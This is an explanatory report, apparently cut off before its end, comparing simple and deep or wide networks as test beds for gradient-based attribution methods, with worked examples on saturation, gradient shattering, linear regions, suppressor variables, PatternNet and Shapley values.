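# Simple or Complex Networks as Test Beds for Gradient-Based Explanation Methods

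## Gradient-based explanations and the choice of a test network

Gradient-based explanation methods estimate which parts of an input drove a neural network's output. Much of the work on them concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a photograph and return a score for each possible label, such as "gazelle" or "airliner". These classifiers don't give a reason for the label they return. The methods suggest a possible reason using the derivative of the score, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes.

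The result is an attribution map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution for a network that takes N input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a review, and produces one score per class. An attribution method assigns each feature a number, its contribution to the score of one chosen class. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form the map. Software usually draws it as a heatmap, with red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower it.

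Two explanation methods can produce quite different maps of the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. To find out which map to believe, researchers have to test the methods on a network. They disagree about what kind of network to use, and much of the disagreement is about size.

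### Depth, width and capacity

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Its units sit in layers, and each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as a nested formula. With three layers of weights it reads

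f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's hold the weights, the b's hold the biases and φ is the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. Without φ the formula would collapse into a single linear expression, however many layers it had.

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines depth as the number of hidden layers and width as the number of units in the largest layer. A network that takes in three numbers, passes them through hidden layers of four, three and four units, and returns two outputs has depth three and width four. Depth is also used more loosely to mean the number of layers. Fleuret's course handout *Benefits of depth* lists 8 layers for the image classifier AlexNet, 16 for VGG16, and 34 to 152 for the ResNet family. These are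 convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel, and the width of such a layer is its number of channels.

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how width affects a network with one hidden layer on a small classification task. Each hidden unit makes one straight cut through the input space, and the output layer combines the cuts. The network is trained from five random starting points at each width, and with four hidden units every run reaches 100% accuracy. When data are scarce, a network with spare capacity can memorise a wrong answer even if it is able to represent the right one.

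Fleuret measures the irregularity of a ReLU network's output by the number of straight pieces in its graph, which can grow exponentially with depth but only linearly with width. Depth therefore allows more intricate functions, but not necessarily more of them. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) measures capacity by counting the different functions an architecture can compute, and by this measure deep architectures tend to have the least capacity, everything else being equal. In the extreme case, a stack of one-unit layers adds no capacity to the layer beneath it. The parameter count (the total number of weights and biases) is the usual stand-in for capacity, but it is only a rough guide because it ignores how the units are arranged.

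### Five methods

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for the class of interest at input x. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when feature i alone changes slightly. The gradient is the vector of all these partial derivatives. Software computes it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer in a single pass from the output to the input.

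The plain gradient, or saliency map, goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

Mᵢ(x) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A gradient-based explanation gives a feature a high score if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. Simonyan and co-authors start from a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. For a colour image, they score each pixel by the largest absolute gradient across its three colour channels. Other authors often keep the sign of the gradient.

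Gradient×Input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the output would drop if the feature went to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just a Black Box*. The estimate is first-order, meaning it extends the slope at the input in a straight line to zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe a side effect of the multiplication. If black has the value 0, black pixels never appear on the map, so the explanation of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

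Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds a reference input x′, the baseline:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each feature's score is its change from the baseline times the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The baseline represents the absence of a signal; for images it is usually a black picture. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the average with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Averaging addresses saturation, in which a feature has changed the output but the gradient at the input is near zero because the function has flattened out.

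SmoothGrad, the proposal of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σⱼ M(x + εⱼ)

Here M is the map from the plain gradient or another method, and each εⱼ is a fresh sample of random noise. The reasoning is that gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average should be more meaningful than the value at one point. A related difficulty is gradient shattering, in which gradients at nearby inputs become less similar as a network gets deeper. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, preferring noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and seeing little change beyond 50 copies.

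Grad-CAM differs from the other four in taking its derivatives at an internal layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of positions in it:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The method weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part, which marks the regions that count in favour of the class. The result is a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells for VGG16), which software then stretches over the full image.

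### Why a map is hard to check

A good map should be faithful, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as the ability of a visualisation to accurately explain the function the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point to. For example, Wang and colleagues recount the case of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the snow, but a viewer who expects to see a dog will probably think the map is wrong.

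Measuring faithfulness directly would require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the network uses. If we had that knowledge, we would not need the explanation. We also can't determine the scores from the prediction alone. As Wang and colleagues observe, a map of d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps fit.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the latter are the ground truth for an explanation of the model, though the two are easily confused. For example, someone could draw artificial birds whose beaks determine their species. If wings and beaks happen to be correlated, a network trained on the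 drawings may still rely on the wings, and a faithful map would then have to show the wings. High accuracy does not rule this out, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues also caution in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

Researchers have therefore turned to indirect tests, which Baer and colleagues sort into two families. Perturbation tests remove the features that a map ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. Localisation tests measure how much of the map overlaps with a region that is supposed to matter. Sundararajan and his co-authors objected to both. Removing pixels may produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone. Comparing a map with a box drawn around an object penalises the map for showing context that the network did use, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They could not think of an empirical test that separated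 the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. The number of tests has still grown, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and a graded one would be more useful. There is some evidence that the degree affects how well people can predict a model's decisions. Baer and colleagues simulated a time-series classifier, so that they knew the correct explanation, and showed 200 participants heatmaps that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

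### A network with a known answer

Linear models escape most of this trouble. Their parameters can serve directly as attributions, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability*, and the product of weight and input is a natural measure of what each feature adds to the total. (A large weight need not mean that a feature predicts the label. It may belong to a suppressor variable, which has no statistical link with the label but lets a good model cancel noise in another feature.) Take the smallest possible test network, with two inputs and no hidden layer:

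f = 3x₁ − 2x₂

Let the input be (1, 1), where f = 1, and the baseline (0, 0), where f = 0. The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. Gradient×Input multiplies each entry by 1 and returns (3, −2). Integrated Gradients also returns (3, −2), because the gradient is constant along the path and each feature differs from its baseline by 1. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. SmoothGrad, with signs kept, averages many copies of (3, −2). Only Simonyan's original formula gives a different result, (3, 2), because it takes absolute values. Grad-CAM does not apply because there is no convolutional layer.

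The right answer is known in this example and all the methods give it, so the example can't be used to choose between them. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and three related methods. They considered whether the scores of a group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. This holds for all five methods and groups of every size if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case all five return the same map. They also found the methods equivalent on a very shallow trained network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context.

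The plain gradient agrees with the others only because both inputs equal 1. At (1, 2) it is still (3, −2), while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients give (3, −4), so the second feature now has the larger score in magnitude. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear forecast of capital, 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is larger for the second investment because an extra dollar there adds more to the final capital. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are valid, since the gradient ranks the investments by the effect of a small change, while these amounts rank them by their contribution to the total.

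A single multiplication is enough to make Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients give different results. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), again with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input returns (1, 1), which adds up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½), because the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline. A test network must contain some nonlinearity of this kind to compare the methods, but the more it contains, the harder it is to say what the right map would be.

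Researchers disagree about which network to use for testing gradient-based explanation methods. Some use a complex network, deep and wide, because they think small networks hide the methods' weaknesses. Others use a simple network because they think the correct explanation is known only for simple networks. A third group tests on the model that needs explaining, because they think a score from any other network applies only to that network, even if it is a retrained copy like those in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

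## The case for deep and wide test networks

Researchers who test on complex networks worry that some failures of gradient-based methods may appear only after the gradient has passed through many nonlinear layers. A method could then do well on a small network and fail on the large ones that people want explained.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain a low prediction from a two-layer network that estimates the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. They multiply each feature's gradient by the feature's distance from a reference value. The resulting explanation is easy to read. The concrete had little cement and was younger than average, which a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset. But for VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier, they consider the gradient too noisy to serve as an explanation.

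The way backpropagation works gives some reason to expect this. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network as a product with two factors for each layer:

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀM₁ · W₂ᵀM₂ · … · WₙᵀMₙ · v

The W's are the weight matrices, and v selects the class of interest. Each M is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which of the layer's units are active at x. The weights are fixed after training, so only the masks change with the input. A network with one hidden layer has one mask, while a network with 50 hidden layers has 50, and a change in any of them alters the whole product.

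This makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular failure needs a deep network. The best-known one does not.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At the baseline x = 0, the unit outputs 1, so f = 0. As x increases from 0 to 1, the unit's output falls to 0 and f rises to 1. Above x = 1, the unit's output stays at 0 and f stays at 1, so the slope of f is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it.

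Now take the input x = 2. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible because there is no other feature. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and Gradient×Input returns 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the right answer:

(2 − 0) · ∫₀¹ f′(2α) dα = 2 · ½ = 1

The slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. SmoothGrad does little better than the plain gradient. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from baseline to input, only about 6 in 1,000 noisy copies fall below x = 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.006.

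Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in a network with a single unit.

Saturation doesn't even require a ReLU. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. They describe saturation as a property of the function's local shape. A tester can therefore check for it on a very small network, where the right answer is obvious. A deep network might still make a useful test, since Sarpong and Commey note that its gradient can be close to zero along long stretches of the path that Integrated Gradients follows. A program that samples the path at too few points could miss the short stretch where the output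 changes.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

Sixt and his co-authors found a failure that builds up with depth in some close relatives of gradient-based methods. These methods send a relevance score backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with the derivative, but they change the rule for passing it between layers. One common rule, used in a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

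The matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows the effect of many such multiplications. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and for these columns it is 0.80. The square has columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976, and the cube has columns (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997. After a few more multiplications the columns are practically parallel, so the product turns any vector into practically a multiple of the same vector.

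In a network, the vector at the far end carries the information from the later layers. Once the product has collapsed to rank one, those layers can change the scale or sign of the map but not its pattern. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one under fairly mild conditions, and in their simulations it converged exponentially fast. Dense layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit connects to only a small patch.

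They then used the LRP variant to explain one VGG-16 prediction for two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical. All the modified rules they analysed except DeepLIFT converged on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The same rule can behave acceptably across two layers but lose all information about the class across sixteen, which gives advocates of deep test networks a strong example.

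However, it does not extend to the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. Their matrices contain both positive and negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues note that the resulting product does not converge.

### Gradient shattering

The plain gradient has its own problem with depth. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found it in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* while studying why residual networks (ResNets) train so much better than plain ones. A residual network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer.

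To isolate the gradient, they built a network that takes in one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They gave it random weights and did not train it. They computed and plotted the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If all the units were linear, the plot would be a flat line.

With one hidden layer, the derivative is a simple sum. In their set-up, unit i switches on when x passes its threshold bᵢ, so

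df/dx = Σ wᵢ, summed over the units with bᵢ < x

where wᵢ is the unit's output weight. As x moves to the right, units switch on one at a time and each adds a small random number to the sum. The derivative therefore follows a random walk. This is brown noise, which wanders up and down but has similar values at neighbouring points. With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, the static of an untuned television, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

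The explanation rests on counting paths. A path runs to the output through one unit in every layer, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. A path is active if all its units are on. The gradient is the sum of the weights of all active paths. Since the connection weights are random with mean zero, the weights of different paths are uncorrelated, and the gradients at two inputs are similar only to the extent that the inputs share active paths.

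Suppose there are L layers of N units, and the weights have variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Balduzzi and his co-authors assume that the two inputs are typical, meaning that each activates half the units in every layer and both activate the same quarter. Coin flips would give these proportions. Then:

- the number of paths active for one input is (N/2)^L
- the number active for both inputs is (N/4)^L
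- the variance of each path's weight is (2/N)^L

The variance of the gradient is (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1. The covariance between the two gradients is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L. Because the variance is 1, this is also their correlation, so each extra layer halves the correlation.

Skip connections slow the decline in correlation because they are active for every input. Each layer of a residual network multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, where the first term comes from the skip connection and the second from the layer itself. After L layers, the variance is 2^L, the covariance is (3/2)^L, and their ratio, the correlation, is (3/4)^L.

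| Layers | Plain network | Residual network without batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |

Most residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance across a batch of examples. This makes a large difference to the correlation, especially with a factor β that shrinks each layer's contribution relative to its skip connection. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues give a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1. A plain network of that depth has a correlation indistinguishable from zero. They also give an approximate rate of decline, 1/(β√L), but it is meant for very deep networks and would give 1 instead of 0.7 when β = 0.1.

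Because the scalar network is artificial, a further experiment repeated the comparison with convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It measured how similar the gradients were across a batch of 256 images. With two layers, both the plain and the residual network showed clear groups of images with similar gradients. These groups soon disappeared as the plain network got deeper, but they were still visible in the residual network at 50 layers.

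### From random networks to trained ones

These theorems describe networks with random weights, but people want explanations of trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left open how it affects training. The figure of 0.00000006 therefore does not estimate what a tester would find in a trained 24-layer classifier.

There is some evidence that trained networks have unstable gradients too. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16, a network without skip connections, successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short distance in a random direction and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed significantly, even though the first and last images looked the same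 to a person and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly. Neither illustration includes a shallower network for comparison, so they don't show whether depth caused the instability.

The halving rule also depends on the assumption about typical inputs, which holds on average with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, and that by layer 50 most units were either always on or always off. Units that never switch can't shatter gradients, so the rule overstates the shattering in these networks.

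Skip connections limit the argument further, since very deep plain networks are rarely worth explaining. When Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10, the plain ReLU network got steadily worse with depth and ended below the 40% accuracy of a linear model. A network initialised to behave linearly, which prevented shattering, performed about as well as a residual network. The theorem therefore predicts the worst shattering for the architectures that are hardest to train.

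The theorem also does not address the speckle that a viewer sees on an attribution map. The speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels at one input, while the theorem compares the same derivative at two different inputs.

The width N cancels out of the calculation, so the correlation at 24 layers is the same for 200 units per layer as for 2,000. Shattering is therefore an argument only for deep test networks, and the case for wide ones has to rest on direct measurements of how explanations change with width.

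### Linear regions

Another common argument for depth is based on the number of places where the gradient can change. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function on each. The gradient is constant within a region and usually jumps at the boundary, so a network with more regions can have more distinct gradients.

Depth can multiply the regions quickly. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example in which four units form a zigzag with four slopes. Feeding the result into an identical layer turns each slope into four, so L layers produce 4^L slopes. Three layers, with 12 units in all, make 64 slopes, while a single layer of 12 units can make at most 13. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for any fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth,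 as the number of Fleuret's straight pieces does.

The condition on the number of inputs matters because an image has thousands of them. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that when the input dimension is large, a network with one hidden layer can have more linear regions than a deep network with the same number of units.

A more serious objection is that these are all maximums. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how many regions an ordinary network has. They proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line through input space is proportional to the total number of units, however the units are arranged. They then trained several networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to between 95% and 98% accuracy, and the number of regions along a line stayed close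 to the number of units throughout training. The exponential examples were also fragile. Adding a little random noise to the weights of a sawtooth network like the one above removed most of its teeth.

A companion paper, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extends the result from lines to volumes of input space. The average number of regions at initialisation has an upper limit that depends on the number of units and inputs but not on depth. In experiments, the number of regions stayed near this limit during training, even when the network had to memorise its data and extra regions would have helped.

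Unlike shattering, these results support the use of wide test networks. More units mean more boundaries, whether the units are stacked or side by side. Hanin and Rolnick also found that the distance from an input to the nearest boundary was roughly one divided by the number of units, so a smaller change to the input can change the gradient in a larger network.

But more boundaries need not make the gradient noisier, because the size of each jump matters too. The 24-layer network of Balduzzi and colleagues has 4,800 hidden units. A network with all 4,800 in one layer should have about as many boundaries along a line, but its gradient would be brown noise instead of white. Path counting explains the difference. If half the units are on, each active unit lies on 1 in 100 of the active paths in the deep network and 1 in 2,400 in the one-layer network, so switching off a unit changes the gradient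 far less in the one-layer network. By this reckoning, adding width makes the jumps more frequent but smaller.

Strictly speaking, the linear-region argument also applies only to networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Of the six image models in its evaluation, four use the smooth functions GELU or SiLU, one mixes ReLU with smooth parts, and only ResNet101 is piecewise linear. The gradient of a network with smooth activations has no sudden jumps, though it may still change rapidly over a short distance.

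### Smoothing as a remedy

The choice of test network matters most for methods that researchers designed or adopted to counter shattering. As the earlier example showed, SmoothGrad adds nothing to the plain gradient on a linear network. A comparison of the two methods on a network with little shattering therefore could not show SmoothGrad's benefit, but SmoothGrad would still need 50 gradient calculations instead of one.

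SmoothGrad averages away whatever changes from one noisy copy to the next. If the gradient is a stable part plus white noise, averaging n copies leaves the stable part unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, or about seven for 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey describe the average of the signed gradients more exactly, as the gradient of a smoothed network whose output at x is the average of the original outputs around x. This identity fails if the program takes absolute values before averaging. Either way, SmoothGrad describes the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood and loses some information about the exact input.

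Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that noisy maps are linked to fluctuating gradients. They allowed that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for another reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

Sampling also has drawbacks. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies fall outside the valid input range and add new noise to the map. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* that users tend to draw too few samples for a precise average. Their alternative, SmoothDiff, splits the averaging into separate steps within the network and applies it only to the nonlinearities that cause shattering. They report that it is more than 100 times faster.

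SmoothTaylor combines SmoothGrad's random sampling with an idea from Integrated Gradients. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, draw R random points z near the input and compute

(1/R) · Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ

Each term is a first-order estimate of how much feature i contributes to the difference in output between x and z. Unlike Integrated Gradients, SmoothTaylor scatters its points around the input and needs no baseline.

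The amount of noise has to match the size of the network's linear regions. If it is too small, nearly all the noisy points fall in the same region as x, where the gradient is constant, so averaging has almost no effect. If it is too large, the points are too far from x for the first-order estimate to be accurate.

Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two trained classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They replaced the highest-scoring parts of each image with random pixels and measured the area under the curve of the falling prediction, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 23.6 on DenseNet121 and 22.9 on ResNet152. SmoothTaylor with moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) and 200 points scored 21.1 and 20.9. With 100 points, noise of 0.0001 gave 23.5 and 23.0, and noise of 2 gave 23.5 and 24.5. Both extremes were barely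 better than Integrated Gradients on DenseNet121 and worse on ResNet152, as expected from the reasoning about linear regions.

The improvement was smaller on ResNet152, although it is the deeper network. Goh and colleagues suggest that its skip connections had already reduced the shattering, leaving less noise to remove. This explanation fits the theorems of Balduzzi and colleagues, but two networks are too few to test it. DenseNet121 also has connections that bypass layers.

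They also tried choosing the noise level separately for each image. When they chose it to maximize smoothness, the maps became smoother but did worse on the perturbation test, scoring 22.1 and 22.5. Smoothing may therefore remove some information about the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) explores this possibility and examines whether the apparent noise comes from the network's own structure.

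## The case for simple test networks

Researchers who prefer simple test networks worry more about not knowing the right answer than about hidden failures. If a method incorrectly explains a network simple enough to work out by hand, they see little reason to trust it on a network too complex to check that way.

Developers usually demonstrate an explanation method on a large classifier and a set of photographs. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues argued that a method should first work reliably in "the limit of simplicity", on a linear model, which is the simplest neural network. They used a linear model and artificial data so that they could decide which part of the input was informative and trace it through the explanation with algebra.

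The linear example at the start of this report used the product of weight and input as the right answer. Kindermans and colleagues dispute that answer, even for a linear model, when the features are correlated.

### A feature that is only noise

Their example has two features:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Here s is the signal, which is also the label the model should predict, and n is noise unrelated to the signal. Feature x₁ alone gives only a noisy reading of the label. Subtracting x₂ removes the noise, since x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear model has the weights (1, −1).

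The gradient is therefore (1, −1), which ranks the two features as equally important. But x₂ is pure noise, and on its own it predicts the label no better than chance. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients have the same problem. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, both methods return (3, −2).

The weights depend more on the noise than on the signal. Doubling the noise in x₁, so that x₁ = s + 2n, changes the best weights to (1, −2), which gives the uninformative feature the larger weight in magnitude. Doubling the signal instead, so that x₁ = 2s + n, shrinks the weights to (½, −½) but leaves them equal in magnitude.

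Feature x₂ is a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes it as independent of the label on its own, but dependent on the label once x₁ is known. For example, if we know only that x₁ is 3, the label is still uncertain, but if we also know that x₂ is 2, the label must be 1.

Suppressors can easily mislead people. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees sex highlighted on the map may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

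### What PatternNet returns

Kindermans and colleagues distinguish the weights, which extract the output from the data, from the pattern, which is the direction in which the data change as the output changes. For a linear unit with output y, they estimate the pattern as

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, y equals s. Because the noise is independent of the signal, the covariance of x₁ with s is the variance of s, and the covariance of x₂ with s is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0).

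Their method PatternNet works backwards through a network as the gradient does, but replaces each layer's weights with patterns estimated from training data. For this model, it returns (1, 0). A companion method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern. For the input (3, 2), it also returns (1, 0), which assigns the whole output to x₁.

A ReLU unit needs two patterns, one for inputs that activate it and one for inputs that don't. Kindermans and colleagues estimated these patterns for VGG-16. In the first of two tests, they subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how much of the unit's output they could still recover from the remainder. Subtracting along the weights did little better in the higher layers than subtracting along a random direction, while subtracting along the learned patterns did much better. This suggests that a trained deep network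 also uses many of its weights to cancel noise.

The second test replaced patches of the image in order of importance and tracked the deep classifier's confidence. The two-part patterns made it drop fastest, by a large margin. The single linear pattern solves the two-feature linear example perfectly, but in this test it did worse than the weights and beat only a random ordering.

### A linear benchmark

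Wilming and colleagues turned the two-feature example into a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images. Each image is the sum of three components:

- a signal with blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depends on the class
- a distractor with blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength varies at random
- background noise that is correlated across pixels

The upper right corner contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor that overlaps the signal in the upper left corner. Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so the ground truth is the two signal blobs on the left.

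They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from chance with no signal to nearly perfect with the strongest signal. They scored each attribution map by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a map that ranks every important pixel above every unimportant one.

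With the strongest signal, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the linear pattern scored close to 1. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs around one input, levelled off at around 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure how much performance drops. LRP scored in between. The gradient assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner, although for single images it ranked just behind the two pattern methods.

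The benchmark's definition of importance favours the pattern methods because they compute covariance, which is how a statistical association between a pixel and the class appears in linear data. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image barely resembled that image and closely matched the average map. This doesn't lower their scores in a benchmark where the important pixels never move, but it would matter for photographs.

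Wilming and colleagues themselves think solutions for the linear case are unlikely to transfer to non-linear ones. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have since shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark with non-linear tasks.

### Explaining the model or the data

An obvious reply to the two-feature example is that the model does use x₂. If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ rises by 1, the output falls by 1. The gradient with respect to x₂ is exactly −1, and a map that gives x₂ a score of zero leaves this effect out.

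Kindermans and colleagues partly accept this. They say the gradient describes the function, meaning the operations the model uses to extract its output. But they object that it does not show the signal, which is the part of the input that the model extracts.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that either kind of explanation can be right, depending on its purpose. They study Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. This value depends on how one fills in the unknown features.

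The interventional version ignores correlation between known and unknown features. For a linear model, it multiplies each weight by the feature's value minus its mean. If the means are zero, the input (3, 2) gets the scores (3, −2), the same scores that Gradient×Input gives.

The observational version uses the correlations. Suppose that the signal and noise are both normally distributed with variance 1. Then:

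- with neither feature known, the expected output is 0
- with only x₁ = 3 known, it is 1.5, because half of x₁ is probably noise
- with only x₂ = 2 known, it is 0
- with both known, it is 1

Feature x₁ adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.25. Feature x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, for an average of −0.25. These averages are the scores, so taking account of the data greatly reduces the suppressor's score, but not to zero.

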